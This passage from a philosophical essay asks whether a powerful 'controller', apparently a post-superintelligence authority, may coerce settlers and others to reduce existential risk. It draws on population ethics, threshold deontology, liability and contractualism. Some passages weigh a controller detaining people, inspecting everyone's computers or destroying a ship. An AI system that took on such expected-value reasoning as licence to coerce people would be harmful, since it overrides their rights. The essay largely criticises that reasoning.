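| 10¹⁶ | Future people on Earth | 10⁹ | 1 in 10¹³ |
| 10³⁵ | Biological people around other stars | 10²⁸ | 1 in 10³² |
| 10⁵⁸ | Digital minds | 10⁵¹ | 1 in 10⁵⁵ |

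So even with the conservative estimate, letting the settlers go means an expected loss of a billion lives, while stopping them still does harm equivalent to losing 1,000. The two options would be equally bad again only if the chance of catastrophe were a million times smaller.

These totals hold only if civilisation survives every other threat. Bostrom reports that people who have studied the question typically put the total risk of an existential catastrophe this century at 10 to 20 per cent, though these estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement. (An existential catastrophe is the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential.) If the risk stayed at 10 per cent in every century, civilisation would last only about ten more centuries on average. At a billion people per century, that makes ten billion future lives instead of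 10¹⁶, and the expected loss if the settlers go is 1,000 lives. The calculation would still favour coercion, but by two to one instead of a million to one.

A defender of control can reply that a controller would reduce the other risks to almost nothing. To have even a 50 per cent chance of lasting a billion years, a civilisation must keep its average risk below about 1 in 14 million per century. The defender may be right that a controller would achieve this, but then the huge value of the future depends on the controlled order succeeding, so it can't also be independent evidence for that order.

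### The total view

Future lives add to the loss only if it matters that people who could have had good lives never exist. On the total view it does, because a greater sum of well-being makes an outcome better. Bostrom's calculation assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives have twice the value of one, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when it takes place or whether the person exists yet. He presents this as a simplified version of one important class of theories and doesn't try to settle whether it is correct.

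Parfit approaches the total view by comparing two women. One is pregnant and can take a treatment that would benefit her child. The other can have a different, better-off child by postponing her pregnancy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* explains that Parfit thought the change in identity should make no difference, so the second woman ought to wait just as the first ought to take the treatment. A straightforward way to capture this is to compare outcomes by how much well-being they contain, whoever has it, as the total view does.

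The total view is troubling because it lets quantity make up for any loss of quality. Ten billion people with a well-being of 100 each have a total of one trillion, while two trillion people with a well-being of 1 each have a total of two trillion. The second world is better on this view, even though life there is barely worth living. Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion. Greaves's *Population axiology* notes that some defenders of the total view accept it and attribute our revulsion to bias.

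The repugnant conclusion matters here because a controller could claim credit for 10¹⁶ future lives even if hardly any of them were much good. If each were worth only a millionth of an ordinary good life, their expected loss would still equal the settlers' 1,000. Someone who finds the repugnant conclusion absurd therefore has a reason to distrust the sum long before it reaches astronomical figures.

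### Person-affecting views

The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." On person-affecting views, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway, and a person who never exists misses nothing. If the controller counts only the ten billion people already alive, the tie remains, and the controller has no pressing reason to stop the settlers.

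These views face the non-identity problem. Who is born depends on which people meet and when they conceive, so any big enough policy eventually leads to an entirely different set of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* gives the example of an environmentally reckless choice that leaves later generations a damaged planet. Under a more responsible choice, those particular people would very probably never have existed. If an outcome can be bad only by being bad for someone, it is hard to explain what was wrong with the reckless choice.

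The problem is just as awkward in the settlers' case. Suppose the catastrophe comes 300 years after they leave. Had the controller stopped them, different couples would have met and had different children, so the people the catastrophe kills would probably never have existed. If the victims' lives were worth living until then, letting the settlers go was not worse for those victims. On a strict person-affecting view, the controller could therefore ignore their deaths, and if nobody from the present lives until the catastrophe, *V* falls to zero.

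I is difficult to believe that a massacre doesn't count because the decision that led to it also led to the victims' births.

 

How much this matters depends on how long people live. Bostrom and colleagues think superintelligence could plausibly end biological ageing in humans soon after it arrives. If so, most of the ten billion might still be alive after 300 years, and the tie would remain.

Greaves examines several precise versions of the person-affecting idea and finds serious problems with each. If only people who exist now matter, a settlement whose later members are all blissful is no better than one whose later members are all in agony. The claim that adding a person leaves the world exactly as good as before also fails, because it implies that having a settler's child with a well-being of 5 and having one with a well-being of 100 are each exactly as good as having no child. They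 would then be exactly as good as each other, which is clearly false.

A less strict view would give existing people extra weight without ignoring everyone else. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) think this view has wider appeal. But moderate extra weight won't restore the tie. If a future life counted for a thousandth of a present one, the expected loss from letting the settlers go would still be about a million lives. Future lives stop dominating the sum only if each counts for about a millionth of a present one.

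### Critical levels and miserable lives

On critical-level views, the value a new life adds is its well-being minus some positive threshold. Lives barely worth living fall below that threshold, so adding a huge number of them makes the world worse. This avoids the repugnant conclusion as Parfit stated it.

The threshold leads to what Greaves calls the sadistic conclusion. Suppose the threshold is 10. Adding 1,000 people with a well-being of 9 lowers the value of the world by 1,000, while adding ten people with a well-being of −5 lowers it by only 150. Creating ten people whose lives are worse than nothing is then better than creating 1,000 people who are glad to be alive. A lower threshold makes this less troubling but brings back something close to the repugnant conclusion.

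For the settlers, the result depends on how good life would be under the controller. If an ordinary good life is worth 1 and the threshold is 0.2, each descendant contributes 0.8, and coercion is about as easy to justify as on the total view. But if the descendants' lives fell short of the threshold by a ten-thousandth of a life, 10¹⁶ of them would make the world worse by the equivalent of 10¹² lives. That is a hundred times the number of people the catastrophe would kill, so the catastrophe would count as an improvement.

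Many people think there is no moral reason to create a happy person for the sake of her happiness, but a strong reason not to create someone whose life would be nothing but suffering. Few would deny the second claim. Together, though, these claims have an alarming implication. If one in a million of the 10¹⁶ future lives is miserable, there will be 10¹⁰ miserable lives, and the happy ones do not count against them. If each miserable life is as bad as an ordinary life is good, preventing them exactly offsets the deaths of the ten billion people now alive. The controller should then let the settlers go, and if the future contained slightly more misery, the controller should welcome the catastrophe.

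Shulman and Bostrom mention versions of the asymmetry that allow happy lives to offset miserable ones, so the future only has to be positive overall. These versions avoid the alarming implication as long as most future lives are good. They also imply that happy lives matter, at least up to the point where they outweigh the misery.

Greaves explains that these difficulties are to be expected, because several philosophers have proved that no theory can satisfy certain sets of very plausible requirements, such as avoiding both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions. She adds that people who reject consequentialism face essentially the same problem, since similar proofs apply directly to what one ought to choose. A controller would therefore have to act without a theory it could fully defend.

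If the controller handles this uncertainty by weighing each theory by how likely it is to be true, the theory with the largest numbers tends to decide the outcome. Suppose the controller gives the total view a 1 per cent chance of being right. A billion expected lives would still count as ten million, so the controller would stop the settlers because of a theory it considers almost certainly false. Shulman and Bostrom discuss a similar choice between existing humans and new digital minds. They find it more plausible to set aside at least some resources for existing people, even if it would probably be better to give everything to the new minds.

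### Tiny probabilities

If enough future lives are at stake, adding up lives seems to justify coercing almost anyone. Suppose an objector wants to give a speech and would lose a tenth of a life if the controller silenced her. With 10¹⁶ future lives at stake, silencing her does more good than harm if it reduces the chance of a catastrophe by more than 1 in 10¹⁷. With 10⁵⁸ lives at stake, the threshold is 1 in 10⁵⁹. Nobody could show that a speech poses a smaller risk than that, since it might indirectly lead someone to build a weapon.

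In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead defends maximising expected value even in one-off gambles with low probabilities and high stakes. He also argues that it matters that people exist in the future, that a period of flourishing matters no less because others came before it, and that we shouldn't discount future benefits. He concludes that reducing existential risk is probably the most urgent global priority. But he compares it with causes such as health programmes in poor countries, and giving money to one cause instead of another doesn't coerce anybody.

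A good reason not to ignore small probabilities altogether is that they add up. If a thousand groups like the settlers left every year for 10,000 years, and each had a 1 in 10 million chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63 per cent. A controller that dismissed each departure as too unlikely to matter would therefore probably allow a catastrophe.

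A better reply to the objection is that coercion also has tiny risks. Silencing the speaker might itself drive one of her listeners to build a weapon. At 1 in 10¹⁷, nobody knows whether silencing her raises or lowers the chance of catastrophe, so *p* could just as easily be negative. This reply is much weaker where somebody can describe how the danger would arise and why coercion would reduce it. It works fairly well for the speaker, but it works for the settlers only if their 1 in 10 million is the same sort of guess.

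Bostrom points out that very low estimates of risk are often less reliable than they look, because the analysis behind them may contain a mistake. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the settlers' figure rests on an error, and the true chance of catastrophe would then be 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is slightly more than 1 in a million, about eleven times the original estimate. The controller's estimate of how much safety it gains by coercing people may also contain a mistake, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily support coercion.

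It might also help to deny that *V* can grow without limit. On the variable-value theories Greaves describes, each extra life adds less value the more lives there already are, so the value of a population at a given level of well-being approaches a ceiling. If losing the whole future could never be worse than losing a hundred times the present population, the expected loss from the settlers' departure would be 100,000 lives, still a hundred times the loss from stopping them. The ceiling would have to be very low to make much difference, and the version Greaves discusses in most detail also implies the sadistic conclusion.

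Bostrom doesn't treat the sum as a licence. He proposes maxipok, the rule of maximising the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe, as a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and he says there are clearly other moral ends. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that even people who care above all about the very long run shouldn't follow maxipok, because many other interventions rival risk reduction in expected value.

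That argument counts against a controller that relies on large numbers. If the future contains 10¹⁶ lives, making them all even slightly worse is an enormous loss. Suppose that stopping the settlers has a 1 in 10,000 chance of setting a precedent for harsher rule, which would make every later life 0.1% worse. The expected loss is 10¹⁶ × 1/10,000 × 1/1,000, or a billion lives' worth of well-being, which is exactly what the controller hoped to gain. These figures are invented, but so are the settlers', and it would be hard to defend one set while dismissing the other.

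### How the total view can favour the settlers

So far, *V* has included the descendants of everybody except the settlers. On the total view, the settlers' descendants matter just as much. Suppose that the settlement would hold 10¹² good lives that would otherwise never exist, which is what a population of a billion would produce in 100,000 years. The controller now has to compare:

- Expected loss from letting the settlers go: 10¹⁶ × 1/10,000,000 = 10⁹ lives.
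- Loss from stopping them: 10¹² lives, plus the 1,000 lives' worth that the settlers themselves lose.

On the total view, letting them leave adds a thousand times as many expected lives as it puts at risk. Letting them leave remains the better choice unless the chance of catastrophe exceeds about 10¹²/10¹⁶, or 1 in 10,000. In general, the total view favours a departure if the fraction by which the settlement would increase the number of future lives is larger than the chance that it destroys the rest.

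The settlers can't win the argument just by citing a large number of extra lives, because what matters is that number as a fraction of the lives at risk. If the controlled civilisation would spread across the stars and hold 10³⁵ lives without a catastrophe, and the settlement would add 10¹², stopping the settlers preserves more lives in expectation unless the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 10²³. The settlers could answer that their own descendants would spread too. But if both civilisations would fill the same stars, the settlement adds few lives to the total.

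The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that these people "would otherwise never exist". A controller could offer to settle the same star system with people who accept its authority. If it followed through, the total view's only remaining reasons to let the dissenters go would be the delay and the 1,000 lives' worth of harm to them. If the controller kept everyone at home, the total view would count heavily against that decision.

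Even when the total view favours letting the settlers leave, it doesn't protect their freedom to choose. If nobody wanted to go, the same 10¹² lives would justify the controller in forcing 10,000 people onto the ship. A person-affecting view doesn't imply this, but under it the settlers' descendants don't count in their favour either. If the settlers appeal to the 10¹², the controller can appeal to the 10¹⁶, although the settlers might add that a distant settlement would be useful insurance if the controlled civilisation failed.

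### Creating minds without limit

Some dissenters want to stay where they are and create new minds. This would be a much bigger issue with digital minds than with ordinary parenthood, because a program can be copied quickly and exactly. If one digital mind and all its copies each made one copy a day, there would be more than ten billion after 34 days.

Bostrom and colleagues compare support for new minds with child support. In rich countries people may have as many children as they can, and the state helps if the parents can't provide for them. That system would soon collapse if some parents could create arbitrary numbers of children. Without support, though, new minds might get only the resources they need to do their jobs, work as hard as possible, and be deleted once they stopped paying for themselves. Bostrom and colleagues see a choice between accepting that risk and limiting who may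 create new minds, and they prefer limits.

Even if most minds hold back, a few that copy themselves as fast as their resources allow will soon make up almost the whole population. Bostrom and colleagues, citing Bostrom (2004), warn that without effective global coordination, evolution could push society in bad directions that nobody could avoid. This gives the controller a reason to enforce limits on everyone, even if nobody wants to cause destruction.

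But whether the crowded world is worse depends on population ethics. Suppose there are 1,000 units of resources. Ten minds with 100 units each might have a well-being of 80 apiece, for a total of 800, while 1,000 minds with one unit each might have a well-being of 1, for a total of 1,000. The total view favours the crowded world, which is the repugnant conclusion applied as policy. If the lives in the crowded world were slightly worse than nothing, the total view would strongly favour the world with ten minds. On a person-affecting view, the controller can object to the crowding because it impoverishes people who already exist.

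Once the new minds exist, they are among the people who count. Shulman and Bostrom argue that some of them could be "super-beneficiaries", able to get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. On a simple utilitarian view, we would then have to give them everything and let humanity die out if it were no longer useful. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the argument conflates two ways in which digital minds could outweigh us. One digital mind might benefit more than any human, or digital minds might far outnumber humans. The distinction matters if a dissenter makes ten billion copies of herself. No copy has a stronger claim than anyone else, so the copies' claims outweigh ours only if it is right to add them up.

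All this suggests that a controller should act before the minds exist. A limit on creation coerces only the would-be creator, whereas a controller that waited would have to deprive the new minds of resources or delete them. The limit could be a condition rather than a ban. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that anyone who wants to create a mind could first set aside enough money to guarantee it a decent life, much as Yudkowsky's Sysop would require a minimum of matter and computing power. Shulman and Bostrom think societies would probably restrict reproduction if humans could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a machine. They think rules we would accept for ourselves may also be acceptable for digital minds.

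An endowment rule favours the rich, who could have many children while the poor had none. Bostrom and colleagues would allow an occasional child without the parent having to pay an endowment, for as long as the economy grows. The rule also doesn't settle how copies should vote. If they can vote, a democracy must deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of voters, or let people buy elections by making copies of themselves. One suggestion is to make a parent share her vote with her offspring, so that a family's total stays the same.

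These reasons apply less to the settlers than to someone who copies herself at home. If the settlers leave with their own supplies and give up their votes, their descendants can't use up public funds or change the result of an election on Earth. To justify coercing the settlers, the controller would have to show that people in a crowded settlement would come back for more resources, or that it should protect the settlement's later members from their ancestors.

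### Minds created to suffer

A dissenter might also create minds and mistreat them. Bostrom and colleagues use the term "mind crime" for computations that are morally wrong regardless of their effects on the outside world, such as those containing mistreated sentient minds. Developers could commit mind crime by accident, because they often generate large numbers of agents while training an AI system, and nobody knows how sophisticated an agent must be to feel anything.

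If the created minds are sentient, the creator can't defend what she does to them as a private matter. Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings with the same functioning and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whether they run on a brain or a computer and however they came into existence. Having made a child gives parents no right to torture it. Likewise, a mind in a dissenter's computer would be a third party whom the controller has good reason to protect, and stopping the dissenter would be an ordinary case of preventing harm to others.

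The creator might reply that her victims would never have existed if the controller had stopped her. This is the non-identity problem again, but it is a weak defence if their lives are worse than no life at all. Creating such lives is bad on the total view, on critical-level views and on any view that includes the asymmetry. Only a very strict person-affecting theory would give these lives no weight, and Greaves notes that even people drawn to the view that adding happy lives is neutral may well make an exception for miserable ones.

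It is harder to say what the controller should do about a mind that works all day, enjoys it, and disappears in the evening. Its life may be worth living, and without its creator it would never have existed. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that dying so young, when it could have lived much longer, might still be a serious deprivation or an injustice. Bostrom and colleagues also think it may be possible to design a human-level AI that has no interest in avoiding what we would call exploitation. A controller that judged every mind by human standards would sometimes forbid harmless things and might miss real cruelty.

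The controller would also have trouble finding the cruelty, since digital minds can be invisible inside a processor and may have no way to cry out. To catch every offender, it might have to inspect everybody's computers, and so coerce all those who had done nothing wrong as well. Suppose that the inspections harmed each of ten billion people as much as losing a thousandth of a life, which adds up to ten million lives. If they would prevent someone from tormenting a trillion minds, the total view justifies them when the chance of such a crime is above 1 in 100,000. If there is only a 1 per cent chance that the minds can feel anything, the chance of the crime has to be above 1 in 1,000.

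No one could inspect the settlers once they had left. Because digital minds could be so easy to make, a settlement that went wrong might contain far more victims than a good one would contain happy people. If it would hold 10¹⁵ tormented minds, a 1 in 1,000 chance of that would cancel the 10¹² good lives that counted in its favour. The controller could reasonably ask the settlers before they left how they planned to prevent this, but it could not make their descendants keep to the plan.

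## Rights against coercion and when they give way

A controller that adds up lives can accept the settlers' loss if enough other people gain. Someone who believes in rights may object that the settlers' lives are their own, and that the controller is not entitled to take a tenth of each life to make other people safer. According to Premise 3, the settlers' rights do not forbid this. That could be true because the settlers never had such a right, because the right gives way when enough is at stake, or because they lose it by endangering others.

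### Side constraints

The philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known defence of strict rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He treats a right as a side constraint, a limit on what anyone may do to a person for any goal, including protecting rights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* illustrates this with someone who can stop a murderer from killing three people only by killing an innocent fourth. He should do it if the aim is to minimise murders, but he must not if the right not to be killed is a side constraint.

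The controller might also appeal to rights. If the settlers' descendants attacked everyone else, they would violate ten billion people's right to life, so the controller could say that it coerces 10,000 people to prevent an expected 1,000 murders. Nozick calls this reasoning a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejects it along with ordinary utilitarianism.

Nozick's reason is that people are separate. If you accept some pain at the dentist to avoid more later, you are the one who benefits, but no larger being suffers the settlers' loss and then enjoys everybody else's safety. According to the encyclopedia, this argument is too easy, since a utilitarian needn't believe in any such being and can simply hold that it is rational to reduce losses, whoever bears them. Even if other people's safety doesn't make up for what the settlers lose, it takes a further step to conclude that imposing the loss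 wrongs them. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) makes a related objection, that Nozick slides from "to some extent" to "entirely".

In a footnote, Nozick says he hopes largely to avoid the question of whether side constraints are absolute or may give way to avert "catastrophic moral horror". He also allows people to cross some boundaries if they pay compensation. *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* (2026) argues that his conception of natural rights is implicitly restricted. So it isn't clear what he would say about the settlers. The death of ten billion people is surely a catastrophic moral horror, but a 1 in 10 million chance of it may not be.

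Some deontologists (people who think that certain acts are wrong even when they would have the best results) defend a narrower constraint, which forbids only using a person's body, labour or talents without her consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* explains it with two cases. A surgeon who kills a healthy patient to give his organs to five others uses him, because they could not survive without his body. A bystander who diverts a runaway trolley from five workers towards one doesn't use the one, because the five would be just as safe if he had never been there.

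Stopping the settlers is more like diverting the trolley. Locking the settlers in would make everybody else exactly as safe as if the settlers had never existed. A constraint against using people therefore doesn't protect the settlers, though it would if the controller kept them at home for their labour. Nozick's constraint protects them better because it forbids aggression even against people the aggressor has no use for.

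### Thresholds

An absolutist thinks the controller must respect a right whatever the consequences. Kant endorsed the saying that justice should be done though the world perish, which is uncomfortably close to the settlers' case. Most people find absolutism hard to accept. They think it would be wrong to kill an innocent person to save two others, but not to save a million.

Threshold deontology is meant to accommodate both judgements. Alexander (2000), in *Deontology at the Threshold*, describes the legal philosopher Michael Moore's version, in which you may not torture or kill an innocent person to save two or three others, but you may, and perhaps must, if the number is large enough. Shelly Kagan, a critic of deontology, calls such views moderate.

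Suppose the controller may coerce people only if it saves at least 100 expected lives for each person it coerces. In the settlers' case, stopping the departure saves:

- If only people now alive count: 1,000 / 10,000 = 0.1 lives per settler.
- If 10¹⁶ future lives count: 10⁹ / 10⁴ = 100,000 lives per settler.

The first figure is below the threshold by a factor of a thousand, and the second is above it by the same factor. So a threshold deontologist can't tell whether the settlers have a right to leave until she decides whether it matters that future people never exist. This is awkward for a theory of rights, because rights were supposed to protect people from this sort of calculation.

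The threshold still forbids some coercion that would do more good than harm. A catastrophe would have to cost 10¹³ lives for stopping the settlers to save 100 lives per settler. If it would cost less than that but more than 10¹⁰, the controller may not coerce them, even though the benefits would outweigh the harm. For example, if the value of the future has a ceiling of a hundred times the present population, the simple sum still favours coercion, but stopping the settlers saves only ten lives per settler, so the right holds.

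A threshold of 100 lives may be too high when each settler would lose only a tenth of a life. The encyclopedia distinguishes a fixed threshold from a sliding one, which rises with the seriousness of the wrong, so stepping on a snail takes less to justify than stepping on a baby. If the threshold for killing someone is 100, the threshold for taking away a tenth of her life might be 10. Even then, 0.1 lives would be too few and 100,000 would be far more than enough.

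More disturbingly, a fixed threshold seems to remove all of a person's rights together once the stakes are high enough, and it is unclear how the controller should then reason. If it just does whatever has the best expected results, it may destroy the ship with everyone aboard because that is slightly safer than locking the hangar. A sliding threshold requires much higher stakes to justify killing the settlers than detaining them. But arguably it is just consequentialism with extra weight on the harm the controller itself causes. In this case, requiring 100 lives per settler is the same as counting each settler's loss a thousand times.

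### Why 100?

Alexander's main objection is that any threshold is arbitrary. Why should it be 100 rather than 90 or 200? According to *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018), he worries that thresholds are alien to deontology and that deontologists add them only to escape devastating counterexamples.

Anthony Ellis makes a similar point in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*. In his example, terrorists threaten to kill some number of hostages unless you murder someone. If murder is wrong when it saves one hostage and right when it saves 400, there seems to be a number at which it becomes right. Nobody can give a good reason for choosing that number over its neighbours, but the difference between right and wrong can't be arbitrary. Ellis considers the reply that a wise person would use her judgement, and dismisses it as bluff, because judgement needs a basis and nobody has explained how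 to weigh the wrongness of murder against the badness of 27 deaths. He contrasts this with breaking the speed limit to get someone to hospital. People may disagree about when that is justified, but speed limits exist to protect life and limb, so they are comparing the same kind of harm on both sides.

Cook replies that we can set thresholds by appealing democratically to people's common-sense moral intuitions. This may work for hostages, but it is less promising for the settlers, since hardly anyone has a reliable intuition about a 1 in 10 million chance of losing 10¹⁶ lives.

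Ellis may be right that no number is special, but the exact threshold hardly matters in the settlers' case, because any threshold between 1 and 10,000 lives per settler gives the same two answers as 100. The dispute about future lives changes the result by a factor of a million, so anyone asking whether the controller may stop the settlers should consider that dispute first.

Alexander's other objection is that if you are one life short of the threshold for killing an innocent person, it might be permissible to pull somebody else into danger, since you could then kill the innocent person and save everyone. Similarly, if a catastrophe would kill slightly fewer than 10¹³ people, a controller could found a few new colonies within the settlers' range and then detain the settlers to protect the colonists. A rule against counting dangers that the controller has created to reach the threshold would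 prevent this.

The settlers could manipulate the ratio too. If a catastrophe would cost exactly one million lives, stopping 10,000 people saves 100 lives for each person stopped, and the controller may do it. If one more passenger joins and the danger stays the same, the ratio drops to 99.99, and the controller must let all 10,001 go. This move is harder to rule out, because the extra passenger does have a right that the controller would have to infringe.

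### Small chances of vast harm

Examples in this debate usually involve a disaster that is more or less certain unless someone acts, such as a hidden nuclear device that will kill a million people. The danger from the settlers is so remote that the controller would almost certainly save no one by detaining them. A threshold deontologist could reasonably deny that dangers this unlikely count towards the threshold, however many lives are at stake.

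This would be in the spirit of *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett 2024), which defends moderate decision theories against fanatical ones. A theory is fanatical if it would always give up a sure good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. But ignoring all chances below some cutoff creates problems, as Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory*. Whether a chance falls below the cutoff depends on how one divides up the possibilities. A 1 in 10 million chance of catastrophe might be above the cutoff, but if it is spread evenly over a thousand years, the chance for each year is 1 in 10 billion and might fall below it. The controller would also be indifferent between two risks below the cutoff, even if one were much smaller, so it would have no reason to ask the settlers to take safer equipment.

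It is better to assess the risk of a whole policy. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a forum post, uses the example of seatbelts. A single drive is very unlikely to kill you, but the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash are about 1 in 100, so a policy of wearing a seatbelt makes sense. According to the post, this reasoning does not justify arbitrary sacrifices for a one in a million chance of a very large payoff.

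For the controller, the equivalent would be a policy on all departures. The danger would then not be remote, since ten million departures together carry a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe. But stopping all ten million groups would coerce 100 billion people, and if a catastrophe would kill ten billion, the policy would save only about 0.06 lives per person coerced. Grouping the departures answers the complaint that the danger is too unlikely to count, but it brings the controller no closer to the threshold, because only counting future lives can do that.

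Deontologists can also limit how much those lives count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a scale on which saving lives adds at most 100 points, however many are saved, and killing an innocent person subtracts 1,000. You may then never knowingly kill an innocent person, but you may run a risk of up to 10 per cent of killing one if that saves enough lives. If detaining 10,000 innocent people also subtracted more points than saving lives could ever add, the controller could not detain them to save 10¹⁶ or 10⁵⁸ lives. This is still absolutism in a more convenient mathematical form, because the detention would be forbidden even if the catastrophe were certain.

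### Liability to defensive force

Even people with very strict views about rights usually think you may fight off an attacker. They say he is liable to defensive force, meaning that the force doesn't wrong him as long as it is necessary and proportionate. If a dissenter is liable, the controller can justify stopping him without appealing to future lives or to a threshold past which rights give way.

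Philosophers disagree about what makes someone liable. Nozick imagines that you are at the bottom of a well and somebody throws a man down at you. The man would survive the fall but crush you. He is an innocent threat, since he didn't choose to be thrown. Nozick asks whether you may disintegrate him with your ray gun, but doesn't answer. Judith Jarvis Thomson, in *Self-Defense* (1991), thinks you may. She argues that the man will violate your right not to be killed unless you stop him, and that this is enough to justify killing him, whether or not he is at fault.

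Jeff McMahan thinks liability requires moral responsibility for the threat. On his view, the falling man is no more responsible than a bystander, so killing him wrongs him. But McMahan thinks a small degree of responsibility is enough. In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005), he discusses a careful driver who loses control of a well-maintained car and is about to hit a pedestrian. The driver isn't to blame, but she chose to drive knowing that driving carries a small risk, so she is liable and the pedestrian isn't.

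Objectors are no threat on either account. A speech might inspire someone to build a bomb, but then the controller should stop the bomber.

Among the rule-breakers, a torturer and someone building a weapon to use on a city are clearly liable. A physicist whose experiment is about to destroy the planet might be an innocent threat. On Thomson's view, the controller may use force against her anyway. On McMahan's view, she is liable only if she had some reason to think the experiment was dangerous, though the controller could still appeal to a threshold. A parent who wants one more child than her share of matter allows isn't about to kill anyone, so she is liable at most to much milder interference.

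The controller will often be unsure who is liable. The encyclopedia reports a case from Frank Jackson and Michael Smith in which two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. Only shooting them will stop them. You may shoot a murderer but not an innocent threat, and each skier has a small chance of having no idea what he is doing. Suppose that chance is acceptably low for each skier, but the chance that at least one of them is innocent is too high. It would then be permissible to shoot either skier but not both, which is very odd.

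A controller would face this problem on a large scale. If it arrests 500 suspected bomb-makers and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of being innocent, there is a 39 per cent chance that it arrests at least one innocent person. Aboodi, Borer and Enoch suggest considering the risk of wronging each person separately, so the 500 arrests are as defensible as one. This seems right to me as far as the suspects are concerned, because nobody's complaint gets stronger when someone else is arrested. Michael Huemer objects that this approach makes it better to expose a great many people to risks just below the limit than one person to a risk just above it, even if somebody among the many is almost certain to suffer.

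Challengers who try to disable the controller's defences by force endanger everyone those defences protect, and McMahan would probably count them as liable even if they mean well. Those who campaign for a different controller are no more of a threat than objectors. Liability also depends on whether the controller is justified in holding power. If it is wrongly keeping people captive, challengers who fight back may be acting in self-defence, and its guards may be the ones who are liable. So attacks on a controller don't show that it has a right to rule.

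Leavers are a bit like McMahan's driver, since they knowingly choose to do something that carries a small risk. But the pedestrian may use force against the driver because her car is now heading towards him. He had no right to lock her in her house that morning just because some drives end in accidents. The settlers' ship isn't heading towards anyone. If a catastrophe ever comes, the people who cause it might be the settlers' great-grandchildren, who don't exist yet and may have very different values.

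Quarantine is a more promising comparison for a defender of control. Officials may detain a traveller who carries a deadly infection even if she has done nothing wrong, but they need some reason to think she is infected. Nobody would normally detain 10,000 travellers because there is a 1 in 10 million chance that one of them has the plague. If an official did so because this plague would kill everyone on Earth, he would be relying on the size of the disaster, not on anything about the travellers, and would need to show that the disaster passes the threshold.

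The settlers' own duties may be a separate question. The encyclopedia notes that thresholds may apply to a person's freedom to pursue her own projects as well as to her rights. If the settlers believe that leaving puts a billion lives at risk in expectation, perhaps they ought to stay. But that duty wouldn't by itself permit the controller to force them to stay, just as a duty to give to charity doesn't permit your neighbour to take the money.

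### Risk and the harm principle

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use power over someone against his will only to prevent harm to others. His own good isn't a sufficient reason. Under this harm principle, the controller may not stop the settlers on the grounds that the voyage would make them miserable, or silence objectors on the grounds that they would be happier if they stopped objecting. The principle doesn't permit the controller to prevent every harm, either. Mill points out that someone who wins a job by competition harms the other applicants, and he thinks society should usually allow this.

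Mill also allows society to act against "a definite risk of damage", but he doesn't say how large the risk must be. His discussion of poisons helps a little. He would let the authorities ban poisons if people bought them only to commit murder, but because poisons also have innocent uses, he prefers labels and a register of buyers. Starships have innocent uses too, so someone who follows Mill would ask the settlers to declare their cargo before considering whether to ground the ships.

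It is hard to say whether the risk itself harms or wrongs anyone. If the settlement never attacks, people on Earth may live just as they would have without it, apart from any time they spend worrying. But if a woman plays Russian roulette on a sleeping man, the gun doesn't fire, and he never finds out, most people would say that she wronged him. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, deontologists can say that reckless behaviour violates a person's rights even when it doesn't injure them.

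Almost everything we do puts somebody at risk. Nozick considers treating an act as a rights violation if its expected harm exceeds some threshold. But the natural-rights tradition holds that stealing a penny violates the owner's rights, so the threshold would have to be tiny. A 1 in 10 million chance of losing an 80-year life is an expected loss of about four minutes, and plenty of people would rather lose a penny. If the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash are 1 in 100, then about every seven hours an average person runs as large a risk from cars as the settlers impose. We can't say the settlers violate everyone's rights just by imposing such a risk without saying something similar about a lot of drivers.

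One response is that drivers take part in a fair exchange. Nozick discusses Charles Fried's suggestion that people would agree to let each other impose normal risks of death, since each gets the same freedom in return. Similarly, Sven Ove Hansson proposes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. It isn't obvious that the settlers pass this test. Once they have gone, they may do little for the people they left behind, who would still bear the risk.

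The settlers could reply that the relevant system is a general right to leave, which is valuable even to people who never use it. That is a good reply if anyone could actually leave, but if only the rich have access to starships, everyone else bears the risk and gets nothing in return.

### Comparing complaints

Contractualism offers a different way to compare the settlers with everyone else. In T. M. Scanlon's version, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if any principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. To test a principle, we ask how strong a complaint each person would have against it and against the alternatives, without adding the complaints up. So the complaints of people with headaches, however many there are, can't outweigh that of one person who would have to die to cure them.

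Before anyone knows what will happen, each living person outside the settlement faces a 1 in 10 million risk of death if the settlers go. If the controller stops them, each settler is certain to lose a tenth of their life. For people who live to 80, that is an expected loss of four minutes against a certain loss of eight years. The settler's complaint is a million times stronger, and it makes no difference that ten billion people have the weaker one, so the controller has to let the settlers go.

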